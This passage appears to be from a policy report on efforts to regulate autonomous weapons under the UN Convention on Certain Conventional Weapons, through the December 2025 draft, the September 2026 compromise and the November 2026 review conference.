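Keeping a person in the loop would not be enough if that person merely presses a button, as Bode warned again in 2025. To prevent this, Bode and Watts require that operators understand the system and the situation and can question the system's proposals. But their recommendations set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of munitions per operator. A military could therefore assign ten munitions to each operator, certify the operators as trained, and claim that it complied.

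### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, and that commanders and states remain responsible for what they launch. Russia's delegate made this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

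The United States has long relied on national policy. A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but does not require a person to approve each strike. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman defended a similar approach. They expected automation to arrive in steps too small for a ban to separate neatly, and preferred that governments build standards through legal reviews of weapons and shared practice.

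Bode and Watts agree that automation has arrived in small steps, but draw the opposite conclusion. If each state chooses its own form of control and each step looks minor, the standard of human control can fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower it. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't check a policy of "appropriate" judgement against what operators do.

How much a treaty would add to existing law depends on the attack. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was, on the available accounts, a civilian site, and deliberately attacking civilian objects is already illegal. A new rule would have changed little there, except perhaps by making it easier to prove who was responsible. Existing law might have allowed the Ukrainian trial in "Terminator Mode" if only enemy soldiers were in the area, but a ban on target profiles of people would have made it illegal regardless of who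 was there. The argument for a treaty is therefore strongest for attacks on people, where existing law relies most on a judgement that the weapon cannot make.

### What the UN draft contains

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to work out elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be binding. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a single draft.

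The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 reflects some of what Bode and Watts recommended, but usually in a weaker form. Most of the relevant provisions are things that states "should" do.

| Recommendation | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A person assesses each target in real time | No such duty. States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Limits on duration and area | Included, along with limits on the number of attacks and a means of deactivating the weapon or having it disable itself |
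| No machine learning in targeting | Much narrower. A system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning in real time |
| No AWS in populated areas | No ban. States should keep the weapons within a "defined perimeter" |
| No target profiles of people, only objects that are military by nature | No explicit ban on targeting people. States should restrict use to "military objects" |
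| More openness about control and training | States should train operators, but need not publish how |

The phrase "military objects" would exclude people if read literally, but it appears in a list of recommended measures for protecting civilians, not among the prohibitions. It also lacks the words "by nature", so a bridge that an army is using might qualify.

The draft does prohibit states from using an AWS if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects "as required by" the law of armed conflict, but that qualifier means the prohibition largely restates existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that negotiators had deleted a stronger passage that would have required states to ensure that the effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible.

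For loitering munitions, the draft's definition matters more than any of these provisions. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A munition whose operator approves each strike would probably fall outside it, even if the operator knew very little about the target. An earlier version, from July 2024, also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) supported that wording as a way to close loopholes, but it had been removed by December 2025. A treaty based on the later draft would therefore exclude most of the munitions in the catalogue, as their makers describe them, and would not address the problem of nominal approval.

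The provisions that do match are hard to credit to the study, because the ICRC had proposed limits on targets, duration and area two years before Bode and Watts published, and Article 36 promoted similar rules directly to the negotiators. In early 2025, Article 36 (2025) said the draft's combination of prohibitions and positive duties had wide support. The study gave these campaigns a detailed account of existing weapons, but their main proposals did not depend on it.

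### The compromise of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called it "monumental", and the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. But a few days later, Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, so some provisions in the December draft may not have survived.

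One change replaced the central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with "control and human judgment". Now "human" may describe only the judgement, which could allow control by a machine. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text clarifies that humans exercise the control.

Every state had accepted the text, but Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, read the phrase much more narrowly. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Turkey also rejected using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

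Supporters of a treaty still thought they could build on the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it fell short of the progress delegates had made. On the day the group finished, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its parties. It also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general.

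### The review conference of November 2026

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign gave its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

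*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the final night. Supporters had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a binding result. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions".

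States agreed to keep working until 2028 on an instrument whose content and legal status are still not agreed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

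Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of that account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, agrees about Russia's role. The American role is harder to establish. Løvold and activists who spoke to ABC News blame both countries for weakening the text during the week, but in the account of the last hours only Russia objects to specific words.

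China has kept its position vague. At the September meeting its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without saying whether those rules should be binding. Ukraine has military reasons to avoid strict limits. It is defending itself against invasion and has tested self-targeting drones, and it would take a serious risk by giving them up while Russia refused to.

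### Other routes to a treaty

In 2023 Bode and Watts expected a lengthy process and blamed the consensus rule for much of the delay. Løvold now concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it outside the CCW. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, and Russia voted against it. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing the next resolution, which passed in committee by 156 to 5. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can launch treaty negotiations.

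No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States could likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons and carry on as before. Such a treaty might still make these weapons harder to sell, or make their autonomy embarrassing enough that manufacturers stop advertising it, as STM did with the Kargu-2. But it would strengthen human control only if it also affected what the main military powers build and use.
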